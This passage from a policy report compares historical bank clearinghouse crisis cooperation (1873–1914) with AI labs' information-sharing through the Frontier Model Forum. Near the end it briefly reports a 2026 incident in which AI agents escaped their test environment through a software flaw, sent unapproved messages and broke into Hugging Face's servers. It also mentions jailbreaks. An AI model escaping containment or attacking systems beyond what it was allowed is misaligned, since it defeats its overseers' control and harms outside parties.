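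Over the following weeks the Metropolitan borrowed three times its own cash reserves. The bank failed anyway, but the loan helped other members. Many of them had money on deposit with the Metropolitan, so by keeping it open the clearinghouse gave their own depositors less reason to run. Only 20 of the 63 members borrowed, and six banks took 89% of the total. The Treasury offered to repay $10 million of government debt a month early to put cash into the market. Two days later the *New York Times* ran a story headed "Laughing at Secretary Folger", because by then nobody needed the money.

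The sequence in November 1890 was similar, and even faster. The brokerage Decker, Howell & Co. ran out of cash while owing $1.4 million to the Bank of North America, which then came up $900,000 short at the clearing. J. P. Morgan got nine bank presidents to lend it $100,000 each to cover the gap until the clearinghouse could take over. Within about a day the Bank of North America had $900,000 in clearinghouse certificates and had repaid the nine loans.

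Lending quickly was risky because the clearinghouse inspected the three borrowing banks only after it had lent to them. North River Bank received $95,000 of certificates on November 12, and state examiners declared it insolvent later the same day.

Secrecy may also have mattered less than the bankers of 1873 believed. Yale New Bagehot states that the clearinghouse made the borrowers' names public in 1890, though other accounts treat the disclosure as a leak. Either way, no general run followed. Three banks out of more than sixty were in trouble, and naming them may have reassured the customers of the rest.

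The Treasury had already spent $99 million buying back government bonds between July and the start of November that year, nearly six times the value of all the certificates the clearinghouse later issued. It could do this because it happened to have a surplus, most of which it had used up before Decker, Howell failed.

### 1893: an early start that was not enough

Issuing certificates quickly was not enough in 1893. Banks were failing in the West and South, and country banks were drawing down their deposits in New York. Leonard (2022), in the *United States* study of the 1893 crisis, describes how the clearinghouse issued certificates as a precaution. She dates the first issue to June 17, and Gorton and Tallman date it to June 21. By either date, the loan program had been running for about six weeks when New York's banks suspended payments in early August. Across the country, 503 banks failed,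 compared with 18 in 1890.

Sprague argued that certificates can bring on a suspension when banks don't also pool their cash. Suppose a bank is owed $500,000 at the clearing and country banks are asking it for $500,000 in currency. Its debtors would normally bring the cash that afternoon, but in a panic they pay in certificates, and a country bank in Nebraska has no use for a New York certificate. The large banks that held the country's reserves were the most likely to face such demands and to need other members' cash. A pool supplied that cash in 1873, but by 1893 the stronger members would not agree to one.

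Outside New York, people made do with substitutes for cash. *Panic Scrip Issues of 1893, 1907 and 1914*, from the Society of Paper Money Collectors, describes clearinghouse notes in denominations as small as 25 cents. In 1907 the clearinghouse in Portland, Oregon, issued notes secured by wheat, canned fish and lumber.

### 1907: the Knickerbocker Trust

By 1907 New York's trust companies controlled about as much money as its federally chartered national banks. Tallman and Moen, in *Private Sector Responses to the Panic of 1907* (1995), explain why the trust companies were outside the clearinghouse. They could take deposits and clear checks like a bank, but could also own shares and real estate, and they normally kept cash equal to only 5% of their deposits. The banks thought this was unfair competition. In 1903 the clearinghouse demanded that trust companies raise their cash to between 10%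 and 15% of deposits, which drove them out. After that, each trust company needed a member bank to clear its checks, and the member bank could stop at any time.

The panic began when an attempt by the speculator F. Augustus Heinze to corner the shares of a copper company collapsed on October 16. Depositors ran on the banks connected with him. These banks were members of the clearinghouse, which examined them, promised support if Heinze and his associates gave up control, and had them reorganised by October 21.

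That same day the National Bank of Commerce announced that it would no longer clear checks for the Knickerbocker Trust, one of the city's largest trust companies, with $69 million in assets. Tallman and Moen say that the bank's reasons are unclear. That evening Morgan called together five trust company presidents. Benjamin Strong, a younger banker working with Morgan, tried to find out whether the Knickerbocker was solvent, but he could not finish before it opened the next morning. The clearinghouse had no recent examination to give him, since it did not regularly monitor trust companies. Morgan decided not to lend, and so did other institutions. On the morning of October 22 the Knickerbocker paid out more than $6 million, and it closed at noon.

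Depositors began runs on other large trust companies the next day. Morgan's committee first asked the remaining trust companies to contribute to a rescue, but few would. Morgan then turned to the presidents of the big national banks and put together several pools of money over the next few days. The Trust Company of America received several million dollars on October 23. On October 24 Morgan raised about $24 million within minutes for stockbrokers who could not renew their call loans, and the next day he raised nearly $10 million more. Early in November he kept the trust company presidents in his library overnight until they agreed to a $25 million fund for the weaker trust companies. The deal also involved the sale of a steel company, Tennessee Coal.

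The clearinghouse began issuing certificates on October 26, four days after the Knickerbocker closed. The banks restricted cash payments at about the same time.

How much Morgan achieved is still in dispute. Moen and Rodgers, in *J. P. Morgan and Winners and Losers in the 1907 Panic*, find support for the view that he was effective at mobilising private reserves. Runkel (2022), in the *United States* study of 1907, writes that neither his cash nor the Treasury's reassured depositors and investors. Morgan seems to have kept particular firms from failing, but depositors at other trust companies could not know whether he would save theirs too. His 1890 loan had supported the Bank of North America for the hours until it could draw certificates, but the trust companies in 1907 were not entitled to certificates, so he had to keep raising money.

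Frydman and Hilt find in *The Panic of 1907* that the runs came partly from mistaken fears that particular trust companies were involved in the scandal. The runs also hurt other businesses, as corporate clients of the trust companies that lost the most deposits did worse during and after the crisis. A prompt and credible examination might have spared some of these firms, but no one was in a position to carry one out.

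### New York and Chicago compared

Chicago's trust companies operated under state laws much like New York's and had grown just as fast, but the large ones belonged to the clearinghouse. In 1907 its six-man committee consisted of the presidents of the three largest trust companies and three national bank presidents. Chicago had considered imposing a reserve requirement on its trust companies, as New York did, but decided against it.

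Tallman and Moen use this difference as a natural experiment. If depositors distrusted trust companies in general, those in both cities should have suffered. If New York's trust companies suffered because they had no access to the clearinghouse, Chicago's should have fared about as well as Chicago's banks.

| | National banks | Trust companies |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Deposits rose | Deposits fell 48% |
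| Chicago | Demand deposits fell 7% | Demand deposits fell 6% |

The New York figure for trust companies comes from an extract of the book *America's Bank* published by the Numismatic Bibliomania Society, and the other figures come from Tallman and Moen. They may not cover quite the same deposits or dates, so the exact gap deserves little weight, but it is too large for those differences to explain. No bank or trust company failed in Chicago. *Clearinghouse Access and Bank Runs* (Moen and Tallman, 1995) attributes the runs in New York to the trust companies' isolation from the clearinghouse's reserves. *Clearinghouse Membership and Deposit Contraction during the Panic of 1907* (Moen and Tallman, 2000) uses balance sheets from the two cities and finds that members lost a smaller share of their demand deposits than nonmembers.

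It is harder to show that membership caused the difference. The panic started among New York financiers, and Chicago had time to prepare. New York's banks and trust companies also both had more money tied up in the stock market. That could help explain why New York fared worse than Chicago but, as Tallman and Moen point out, not why its trust companies suffered so much more than its banks. Membership in Chicago also came with a permanent clearinghouse examiner and reasonably good relations between banks and trust companies. In New York the two were such bitter rivals that some people suspected the banks of starting the panic to ruin the trust companies, though Morgan's son-in-law replied that no bank would risk a run that might bring it down too.

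Chicago's response was also flawed. The clearinghouse there issued certificates after learning that New York planned to, and its members stopped sending cash to banks in the South and West. After a few days, James Forgan, president of the First National Bank of Chicago, decided this was a mistake and began sending cash to some of them again. Reserves at the city's national banks fell below 18% of deposits, well under the legal minimum of 25%, and confidence still did not return. The mood did not improve until November 6, when the clearinghouse began issuing checks that the public could use as money. Five hundred leading citizens had petitioned for a step like this.

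### 1914: a closed exchange and ready money

The crisis of 1914 began when war broke out in Europe at the end of July and investors there rushed to sell American shares and take the proceeds home in gold. European exchanges closed one after another. On the morning of July 31, with London closed and sell orders having piled up overnight, the governors of the New York Stock Exchange voted not to open.

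Like a suspension of payments, the 1914 closure of the stock exchange worked as a joint pause. It kept foreigners from selling shares on the exchange and converting the dollars into gold, and it spared banks from marking down the collateral behind their call loans. In 1873 the exchange had asked the clearinghouse to guarantee brokers' overdrafts and to suspend the collection of call loans for ten days. The banks refused, arguing that the plan protected the exchange at their expense. But in 1914 the bankers had more reason to want the exchange closed than open.

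The decision to close the exchange took a morning, but reopening it took more than four months. Some brokers soon began trading in the street nearby, outside the exchange's control. Bond trading resumed at the end of November, and share trading resumed on December 12, under restrictions.

The banks also had a source of cash that earlier generations lacked. After the 1907 panic, Congress had passed the Aldrich-Vreeland Act, which allowed national banks to issue emergency currency, and the Treasury had printed the notes in advance. Treasury Secretary William McAdoo met New York's bankers on August 2, and Congress loosened the limits on the currency two days later. At the peak, banks across the country had more than $360 million of the emergency notes outstanding. New York's clearinghouse also issued about $125 million of certificates, so members could settle with each other in certificates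 and pay their customers in notes. Unlike the certificates, the notes added to the cash that frightened depositors would accept. New York's trust companies, which had been outside the clearinghouse in 1907, had returned to it in 1911.

The banks did not suspend payments. Tallman and Moen note that banks issued the emergency currency only once, and that some scholars, including Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, considered it effective and better than the Federal Reserve System that replaced it. One success is weak evidence, and the stock exchange closed the same week the new money arrived, so their effects are difficult to separate. The Federal Reserve's banks opened that November, so nobody tested the currency again.

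### Was the clearinghouse a good lender of last resort?

A lender of last resort lends to sound banks in a panic when nobody else will. *Fighting Financial Crises* (2018), Gorton and Tallman's book on these panics, treats the clearinghouses as skilled in this role. According to Dighe's review, the book's lessons include lending heavily to banks in need, keeping the most important institutions open until the crisis is over, and suspending laws that get in the way. The book does not propose going back to private clearinghouses. *Clearing House Currency*, a 2014 article in the *Cato Journal*, comes closer to doing so, judging that they "worked remarkably well and could have endured".

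Sprague blamed the leading New York banks for suspending payments in 1907 when, in his view, they had enough cash to continue. He also faulted the clearinghouse for not issuing certificates until the panic was well under way, which left Morgan to improvise. The economic historian Elmus Wicker, in *Banking Panics of the Gilded Age* (2000), calls 1884 an "unheralded success story" and credits prompt action in 1890 with heading off a panic. He regards 1893 and 1907 as failures of leadership by bankers who had the means to do better. *On the Origins of the Federal Reserve System and Its Structure* (Humpage, 2023) calls the 1907 response "slow, discriminative, and insufficient".

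How well cooperation worked in 1884 and 1890 depends on whether those panics were small to begin with or quick action kept them small. Tallman, in *The Panic of 1907*, classes both as minor beside 1873, 1893 and 1907. Wicker thinks that 1890 had many of the features of a severe panic and could have become one. The Comptroller, writing within months of the 1884 panic, credited the certificates with calming the whole country. No one can know how 1890 would have gone without certificates, and the Treasury's $99 million makes their effect even harder to judge. The evidence from 1884 is clearer because the Treasury barely acted, but the clearinghouse had only three troubled members to deal with and could let one of them fail.

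Some of the evidence on suspension favours Sprague. According to Tallman and Moen, reserves at New York's national banks rarely fell below the legal 25% in 1907. In 1873 the banks had ignored that minimum and let their cash run down to almost nothing. Banks that issued certificates while restricting withdrawals were keeping much of the cash that the certificates had freed. But Chicago's experience counts against him, because banks there resumed some payments and ran their reserves far below the minimum, yet failed to restore confidence. New York held the entire country's reserves, and its bankers could reasonably fear that paying freely would empty their vaults without ending the panic. They seem to have suspended sooner than they had to in 1907, but it is much less certain that they could have avoided suspending altogether.

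Sprague's complaint that the clearinghouse issued certificates too late is weaker than it looks. Tallman and Moen doubt that issuing them earlier would have done much for the trust companies, which could not borrow them. Issuing them on October 22 would have helped the national banks, but their deposits were rising anyway.

Moen and Tallman (2013), in *Close but Not a Central Bank*, raise a different objection, that the members were not as united as Cannon described. In 1873, 33 of the 60 members borrowed certificates, and later research found that all 33 used them to settle real debts. In 1890, 24 of 66 borrowed. These figures weaken Cannon's account more than they weaken the case for the clearinghouse. A lender of last resort should expect most of its money to go to the few who need it, and the members that did not borrow still shared the risk.

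### What separated success from failure

At least one case supports each of the following conditions, but six crises are too few to show which condition mattered most, and several conditions changed together.

1. The group acted while the trouble was still confined to a few members. In 1884 it met on the day the Metropolitan closed, and the panic hardly left New York. Acting early was not sufficient, as 1893 showed.

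2. The firms most likely to fail were inside the arrangement. Chicago's bankers had seen what happened otherwise in December 1896, when the clearinghouse put up about $600,000 to close the Atlas National Bank and pay its depositors. The plan left out a savings bank under the same directors, which was well run and had a good name. Depositors ran on it at once, and it was in receivership within a month. New York's bankers learned this from the trust companies in 1907, and afterwards, Moen and Tallman (1999) argue, they wanted every such firm to belong to one system.

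3. Somebody already knew the condition of the firm that needed help. Morgan refused the Knickerbocker because Strong could not value its assets overnight. Chicago's examiner knew the members' books before the panic began. An AI lab that asked its rivals to act on a warning at the weekend would be asking them to trust an assessment that they had no time to repeat.

4. The strongest members expected to be treated fairly afterwards. In 1873 the cautious banks shared their cash in return for a reform that never came. They did not share it again, and twenty years later the clearinghouse had certificates but no pool.

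5. Someone could commit the whole group, including members who would rather have let a rival go under. In December 1905 the Illinois state auditor threatened to close a chain of banks owned by John Walsh. Many Chicago bankers thought that a failure would teach others a lesson. Forgan persuaded them to guarantee the deposits instead, at a loss to themselves, and there were no runs. The trust company presidents whom Morgan gathered in October 1907 had no common organisation and no rules that bound them, and most kept their money.

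6. The group could draw on something beyond its own reserves. In 1873 the members shared their cash about as well as anyone could have asked, and there was not enough of it. In 1914 the Treasury had the notes printed before the crisis began.

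## Was the clearinghouses' crisis cooperation legal?

Only some of the clearinghouses' crisis cooperation was legal, but the authorities tolerated nearly all of it during a panic. Courts accepted loan certificates that banks used only among themselves, but ruled against a clearinghouse that took a failed member's money. The more serious accusations, that clearinghouses issued unlawful currency and fixed prices, came from an economist and a congressional committee, whose opinions had no legal force.

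### Certificates and the currency laws

Congress had put a 10% tax on privately issued notes that circulated as money, to make them too expensive to issue. National banks also had to hold minimum reserves and pay their depositors on demand. John DeWitt Warner, a New York congressman, complained in *The Currency Famine of 1893* that "most carefully drawn statutes" forbade Americans the most natural remedies for a shortage of cash. The clearinghouses used those remedies anyway and did not pay the tax.

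New York's certificates, which stayed among the banks, were easier to defend legally than the small notes that clearinghouses elsewhere issued to the public. The economist A. Piatt Andrew estimated in *Substitutes for Cash in the Panic of 1907* (1908) that Americans used about $334 million of cash substitutes during the panic. Large certificates for settling between banks accounted for $238 million. The other $96 million consisted of small certificates, clearinghouse checks, cashier's checks and employers' pay checks, which people passed from hand to hand.

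Andrew thought most of this currency was illegal. Holders usually could not demand cash for it, so he called it "an inconvertible paper money issued without the sanction of law". He added that nobody had thought of prosecuting the issuers, and that the currency had probably prevented a great many bankruptcies.

Officials had little to gain from enforcing the law. If a national bank let its reserves run too low and failed to restore them, the Comptroller of the Currency could put it into receivership, which in a panic would have turned a shortage of cash into a failure. Herrick wrote in *The Panic of 1907 and Some of Its Lessons* that New York's national banks fell more than $54 million below their legal reserve that year. This seems to conflict with Tallman and Moen's later finding that these banks rarely fell below it, but if Herrick's figures are right, strict enforcement would have threatened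 the largest banks in the country. Some western governors helped lawfully by declaring legal holidays, on which banks did not have to pay.

The banks were protected only as long as officials and customers tolerated their actions. If a depositor sued a bank for refusing to pay cash, the bank had no statute to cite in its defense.

### What the courts decided

In *Philler v. Patterson*, the leading case on certificates, Philadelphia's clearinghouse committee sued Patterson for payment of a promissory note. He had signed the note as a favour to F. W. Kennedy, the president of the city's Spring Garden National Bank, and the committee held it as collateral for certificates. Patterson argued that the laws governing national banks gave the committee no right to sue. If he had won, clearinghouses might have been unable to collect on their collateral, and members would have had good reason to refuse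 each other's certificates.

Pennsylvania's Supreme Court ruled for the committee in 1895. In the court's opinion, Justice Williams described the association as an agreement among 38 national banks to settle their daily balances at one time and place. The banks added loan certificates to the arrangement in 1873. Williams saw the whole plan as an improved method of doing ordinary banking business and found no national-bank statute that it broke. As far as he knew, no court had held otherwise.

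The ruling was narrow. Williams was considering certificates that banks used to settle with each other, and he did not discuss the currency tax, notes for the public or suspension of payments. He also did not consider the Sherman Act, then five years old. He relied on a description of the Philadelphia association, writing that it "does not provide for any united action for any business purpose". That description would not have fitted every clearinghouse. New York's, for example, began setting its members' prices four years later.

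In *Yardley v. Philler* (1897), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the same Philadelphia association. On March 20, 1891, the Comptroller closed the Keystone National Bank after the morning exchange of checks but before the hour for payment. Other members owed Keystone $70,005 for the checks it had handed over that morning. Their claims against Keystone added up to more than that, but they returned most of them to their own customers. The manager used $41,197 of Keystone's money to pay what it still owed in the clearing. The committee kept the remaining $28,808 and put it toward Keystone's debt for loan certificates.

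The Court held that the committee had no right to the $28,808. The clearinghouse was holding the money as Keystone's agent, and Keystone had never agreed to let the money go toward certificates. By taking it after the bank had failed, the committee put itself ahead of Keystone's other creditors, which the banking laws forbade. In 1906 Justice White, who had written the *Yardley* opinion, applied a similar rule in a bankruptcy case, holding that a clearinghouse that knew a bank had failed could not use that bank's credit to pay the other members' claims.

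White did not object to the certificates, which he described in *Yardley* as "fortifying the credit of one by the credit of all". He also assumed that the committee could keep the collateral Keystone had pledged before it failed. Rescuers could therefore protect themselves through terms agreed before a bank became insolvent, but could not improve those terms afterward.

### The Pujo Committee and price-fixing

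In 1912 the House of Representatives began investigating whether a few financiers controlled the country's money and credit. A committee under Arsène Pujo, a Louisiana Democrat, included the clearinghouses in this investigation. The Pujo Committee's *Report of the Committee Appointed Pursuant to House Resolutions 429 and 504* (1913) praised daily clearing as "most useful", but argued that banks could no longer do without it and that the associations were exploiting this dependence for other ends. According to *Money Trust Does Exist*, a newspaper story from the week the report came out, Pujo and six other Democrats signed the majority report.

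The committee's clearest example was the charge for collecting out-of-town checks. Banks had once competed over this service, and many did it free for good customers. Holdsworth's *Regional Clearing Houses* describes how New York's clearinghouse divided the country into three zones and set charges for them. By 1913, 91 of the 242 American clearinghouses had uniform charges of some kind. New York's clearinghouse fined a bank $5,000 for breaking the rule and could expel it for a second offence. The clearinghouses played no part in collecting these checks, so they could not claim to be charging for a service of their own.

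Members of the New York clearinghouse collected about $4.9 billion of out-of-town checks in an average year. William Sherer, the clearinghouse's manager, first estimated that this brought them $50 million in revenue. The next day, after talking to the chairman of the clearing-house committee, he cut his estimate to $17 million. The chairman's successor disputed both figures. Even the lower estimate is about 35 cents for every $100 collected.

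The banks replied that they had been losing money on the service. The Pujo Committee objected that the banks' calculations ignored what they earned by lending out the same customers' deposits, and that Philadelphia's banks managed without a uniform charge. The bankers' own testimony hurt their case more. A. Barton Hepburn of the Chase National Bank agreed that without the rule, banks would compete and customers could expect better terms. Walter Frew, who by then chaired New York's clearing-house committee, said the rule had stopped competition that the association considered ruinous, but admitted when pressed that it had not been ruinous to his own bank.

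Some clearinghouses went further and set the interest that members could pay on deposits. Cannon had described this in his book as one of a clearinghouse's special functions, but under questioning he agreed that it was "vicious" and contrary to law. In Salt Lake City, the National Copper Bank rejected such a rule. The other members doubted that they could expel it, so they all resigned, leaving it as the only member, and founded a new association that also fixed opening hours and the price of check books.

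The committee concluded that uniform collection charges violated the Sherman Act. The Supreme Court had recently held that a correspondence school was engaged in interstate commerce when it taught students in other states. The committee reasoned that banks collecting checks across state lines were also engaged in interstate commerce, and that an agreement to charge the same price restrained it. It also argued that a national bank violated its charter by letting an outside body make decisions that belonged to its directors. It wanted the Comptroller to threaten offenders with the loss of their charters.

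This was a strong argument, but it came from a committee of Congress, not a court, and it was about prices in normal times. The committee criticised loan certificates for different reasons and did not call them a restraint of trade.

### Rivals with the power to close a bank

To join New York's clearinghouse, a bank needed $1 million of capital and the votes of three-quarters of the existing members, who were its competitors. Smaller banks depended on a member to clear their checks, as the Knickerbocker Trust had. Sherer testified that even a rumour that a bank had lost this service was sure to start a run.

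In October 1907 the clearing-house committee told one member, the Oriental Bank, to stop clearing for two Brooklyn banks. Oriental's president testified that he protested and came away believing the banks could stay if each raised its balance with Oriental to $500,000, which he thought one of them had done. The committee made him cut off both. The banks had nobody to appeal to, and they closed within a day or two. His testimony does not establish whether they were sound, so the committee may have had good reasons.

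Loan certificates gave the same few people even more power. In the 1907 panic, the Mechanics & Traders Bank borrowed $2.1 million in certificates against collateral with a face value of $6.4 million. The ten bankers who handled such requests included the president and vice president of the Corn Exchange Bank, which had branches close to those of Mechanics & Traders in three parts of the city. On January 25, 1908, the clearing-house committee told Mechanics & Traders and three other banks to retire their certificates by a deadline. The newspapers published the notice, and the banks closed after depositors ran on them.

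Mechanics & Traders repaid the clearinghouse in full within 40 days. The Oriental Bank, one of the other three, was also solvent. Some years later, the Corn Exchange Bank took over at least one of Mechanics & Traders' old branches. The Pujo Committee said it did not suspect the two Corn Exchange men of seeking an advantage, but thought nobody should be in a position to judge a competitor's request for help. Hepburn, who had been away when the notice went out, called it a mistake.

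However, in a 2010 study of who took certificates in 1907, Tallman and Moen found that the six largest banks requested more than they needed for themselves, much as the collective interest required. Both findings can be true, because large banks could support the system as a whole while treating a particular small bank carelessly or unfairly. AI labs would face a similar problem if they gave a committee of competitors the power to decide whose model was safe enough to release.

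Inspection worried the Pujo Committee for a related reason. The New York clearinghouse had dropped its earlier objections to inspection and hired a chief examiner with 12 assistants, while the Comptroller had only two people examining national banks in the city. Federal examiners exchanged information with the clearinghouse's staff about who had borrowed what, so the Comptroller was sharing with a private association the kind of information he would not give the House.

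The committee's main remedy was public oversight. The committee would have allowed certificates until Congress found something better, but only if the government controlled when clearinghouses issued and retired them. A bank could have appealed a clearinghouse committee's decision to the Comptroller or its state regulator. Small, sound banks would have had a right to join, public examiners would have replaced private ones at the banks' expense, and clearinghouses would have been barred from setting prices.

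The bankers conceded more than one might expect. Frew said he would not mind if the clearinghouse needed an official's approval to expel a bank, and that it would be better to include every well-managed bank. Cannon favoured regulation by law. They defended their record more than their powers, which one witness said had "always been administered with care". In December 1912, while the hearings continued, the New York clearinghouse added to its list of towns whose checks members could collect free, but kept the rule for all other towns.

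The committee could not get access to the banks' books, and its lawyer asked some very leading questions. Both problems weaken the committee's wider claims about a "money trust". Its findings on clearinghouses are more reliable because they rest on written rules and on admissions by the people who ran them.

### Roosevelt and Tennessee Coal and Iron

The best-known antitrust case to come out of the 1907 panic was about a corporate takeover in which the clearinghouse had no part. It is relevant here because it tested how much an official's informal approval was worth after the emergency had passed.

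By the first weekend of November 1907 the brokerage Moore & Schley was close to failing. It had borrowed heavily against its shares in Tennessee Coal and Iron, a southern steel company, and could not have sold those shares quickly. J. P. Morgan proposed that US Steel, the country's largest steelmaker, buy Tennessee Coal and Iron with its own bonds, which lenders would trust more than the shares. US Steel's chairman, Elbert Gary, wanted to speak to President Theodore Roosevelt before going ahead. He and Henry Clay Frick, a director, travelled to Washington overnight and saw Roosevelt on Monday, November 4, before the stock exchange opened.

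Roosevelt described the meeting in a letter to his attorney general the same day. His visitors had told him that an important firm, which they did not name, would probably fail without the deal. They said that US Steel would not have wanted to buy the company in ordinary times, and that its share of the industry would stay at around 60%. Roosevelt answered that he could not advise them to buy, but felt it "no public duty of mine" to object. He had only their account and had to decide within hours.

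In October 1911 William Howard Taft's administration sued to break up US Steel. It listed the purchase among the company's steps toward monopoly and alleged that Gary and Frick had not told Roosevelt the whole story. Roosevelt insisted that they had not deceived him. The suit infuriated him and helped end his friendship with Taft. US Steel had to defend itself for more than eight years.

The Supreme Court ruled for US Steel in March 1920, by four votes to three. The majority held that size alone was not an offence, and that the company had never been powerful enough to control prices without its competitors' help. On the Tennessee purchase, it wrote that Roosevelt's approval "did not make it legal, but it gives assurance of its legality". His approval therefore counted as evidence of good faith, but it was not a defence and had not prevented the suit.

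The same opinion shows how emergency cooperation can outlast the emergency. In November 1907 Gary began inviting rival steelmakers to dinner to discourage them from cutting prices in the panic. The dinners worked so well that he kept holding them after business recovered. US Steel gave them up some months before the government sued, which helped its defence. If AI labs agreed to a joint pause, their executives could likewise start using meetings about the danger to discuss launch dates.

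### From toleration to public authority

Congress dealt with the problem of unlawful currency first. Numismatic News' *Creation of Money by the Aldrich-Vreeland Act of 1908* explains that at the time of the 1907 panic, a national bank could not issue notes worth more than its paid-in capital. Capital changed slowly, so the supply of notes could not grow in a crisis. The Aldrich-Vreeland Act of May 30, 1908, let groups of national banks, with the Treasury's approval, issue extra notes against a wider range of assets.

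The new law borrowed heavily from the clearinghouses. *The Aldrich-Vreeland Act of 1908*, a textbook account, stresses that it gave official status to arrangements that banks had improvised in earlier panics. Under the act, banks formed associations, committees valued the collateral, and members were jointly responsible for the notes. A tax that rose the longer the notes stayed in circulation served the same purpose as the interest on loan certificates.

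| | New York loan certificates, 1907 | Emergency notes, 1908 act | Federal Reserve loans, 1913 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved them | A committee of rival bankers | An association of at least ten national banks, then the Treasury | A regional reserve bank, under a public board |
| Who could borrow | Clearinghouse members | National banks in an association | National banks, and state banks and trust companies that joined |
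| What the borrower received | Paper for paying other members | Notes the public could spend | Reserve deposits or notes the public could spend |
| Who bore losses if the borrower and its collateral fell short | Other members | Other banks in the association | The reserve bank |

The 1908 act removed the legal doubt about emergency money but left two of the clearinghouses' weaknesses. Bankers still judged their competitors' collateral, although the Treasury now made the final decision. State-chartered trust companies, where the worst runs of 1907 had occurred, could not take part. Congress also set the law to expire in 1914, and banks could use it when war broke out that summer only because the Federal Reserve Act had extended it for a year.

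The Federal Reserve Act of December 1913 changed who was responsible for ending a panic. A House Committee on Banking and Currency report that September described the bill as a way to set up federal reserve banks and "furnish an elastic currency", meaning one that could expand when people needed more cash. A bank in trouble could now borrow from a reserve bank against its business customers' promissory notes. Unlike a clearinghouse, the reserve bank had money of its own to lend. National banks had to join. Private bankers kept some influence, because member banks elected most of each reserve bank's directors, but a board in Washington supervised the reserve banks.

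The law also moved some pricing decisions out of private hands. *Some Phases of the New Check Collection System* quotes the provision that the Federal Reserve Board "shall by rule, fix the charges" that member banks could collect from customers whose checks cleared through a reserve bank. *National Banking under the Federal Reserve System* reproduces a further provision that made banks' charges for collecting or paying checks subject to the Board's regulation and capped them at 10 cents per $100. Customers still paid prices set by someone other than their own bank, but a public body now set them under a statute.

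Neither act banned loan certificates, and New York's clearinghouse issued them again in 1914. Private clearinghouses also survived, with a smaller role. According to *Member Bank Clearings and Collections Continued*, the Boston Reserve Bank took over running the Boston Clearing House in July 1916, and the clearinghouse's officers and clerks became its employees. The association remained voluntary and continued to supervise its members, but they now settled their balances through the reserve bank.

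## What do rival labs tell each other about threats?

Six large US developers have an agreement that lets them warn each other about attackers, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their models. It is voluntary, and there is no public evidence that any of them used it during the incidents of 2026. California and the EU require developers to report some incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, but those reports go to governments, not other labs.

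### What the six companies agreed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out what the firms could share and how to protect them legally. In a more modest effort, the Forum had also helped notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) that Anthropic had published and about OpenAI's published threat reports.

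The agreement covers three kinds of information. The table's last column is a guess at what OpenAI could have shared in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

| Category | The Forum's examples | What might have qualified in July |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data, other ways past a model's safeguards | The software flaw that let the agents out of their test environment |
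| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods, technical traces of an attack | Perhaps nothing |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons; hacking; models acting autonomously | The discovery that agents could break into a company unaided |

The middle row is doubtful because the Forum defines threats as attempts to break into or manipulate frontier models. In the Hugging Face incident, a model instead attacked another company's servers. The agreement seems aimed more at hostile outsiders than at a member's own runaway agents, although "model autonomy" is among the capabilities of concern.

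Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or looking for the same flaw in their own systems. This should make it easier for a lab to admit a weakness, because rivals are not allowed to use the admission to improve their products. The Frontier Model Forum has not explained how anyone would notice a violation. Incident response is also on the list, but the Forum describes it as strengthening response plans "in advance". The agreement therefore helps members prepare for an emergency but does not set out what they should do during one.

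### What is public about its use

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress report from February 2026, states that members had shared all three kinds of information, and mentions security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the shared material to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which are questions about biology or hacking that could come from a researcher or an attacker, and to build datasets for testing how models answer them. In May the Forum added that sharing had led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it did not describe any of them.

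None of this shows how much the labs tell each other. The Forum has not published how many warnings are sent, how long they take to arrive, or how many members contribute. Its descriptions would fit a channel that carried two warnings a year or two hundred. It is also unclear whether warnings go to all six companies or only some, and whether anyone is on call to receive them at weekends. The Forum calls the arrangement voluntary and has never mentioned a duty to report anything.

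The Forum's membership has large gaps. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, neither SpaceXAI nor any startup or smaller company belongs. Hugging Face, the victim in July, is not a member either. In February the Forum planned to try sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. New York's clearinghouse had a similar gap in the panic of 1907, when the most exposed firms were outside it.

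### Was the channel used in 2026?

The Frontier Model Forum's page of updates, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists nothing later than May 12, two months before the breach. That is weak evidence that members didn't warn each other, since any warnings could have been confidential. But a warning before July 19 would have had to come from a company that did not yet understand what its own agents were doing.

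In May the Forum argued that near misses and other worrying signs will often fall below the threshold for a formal report to government, and that voluntary sharing suits them better. The unapproved messages that OpenAI's staff noticed about two weeks later, and the alert of June 27, were early signs of this kind, and other labs could have looked for them in their own tests. But even with an agreement to share warnings, a company cannot pass one on until it reaches the right people inside the company, and at OpenAI it had not yet reached them.

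Some cooperation began after the breach. In mid-September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a briefing in Washington that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). The work therefore probably started in August. It is unclear from Lehane's remark whether the three companies were exchanging warnings about incidents or discussing longer-term measures.

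### Distillation as a test case

Labs should find it easiest to share information when an outsider is harming all of them, and distillation is such a case. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more advanced "teacher" model (Toner, 2026). Companies do this legitimately with their own models. The dispute is about developers who do it to a competitor's model on an industrial scale, in breach of the competitor's terms of service.

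American labs have accused Chinese labs of copying their models since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. According to FDD (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, OpenAI and Microsoft accused DeepSeek, outside experts thought DeepSeek had also copied from Google's Gemini, and Anthropic accused three Chinese firms.

The labs have a commercial reason to object to distillation, but it also creates a safety problem. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee on June 4, 2026 that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. He argued that if the student model is then released with open weights, anyone can use those abilities without a company watching for misuse (Meserole, 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

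Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect distillation. This sharing is the clearest public example of rival labs using the Forum against a specific threat.

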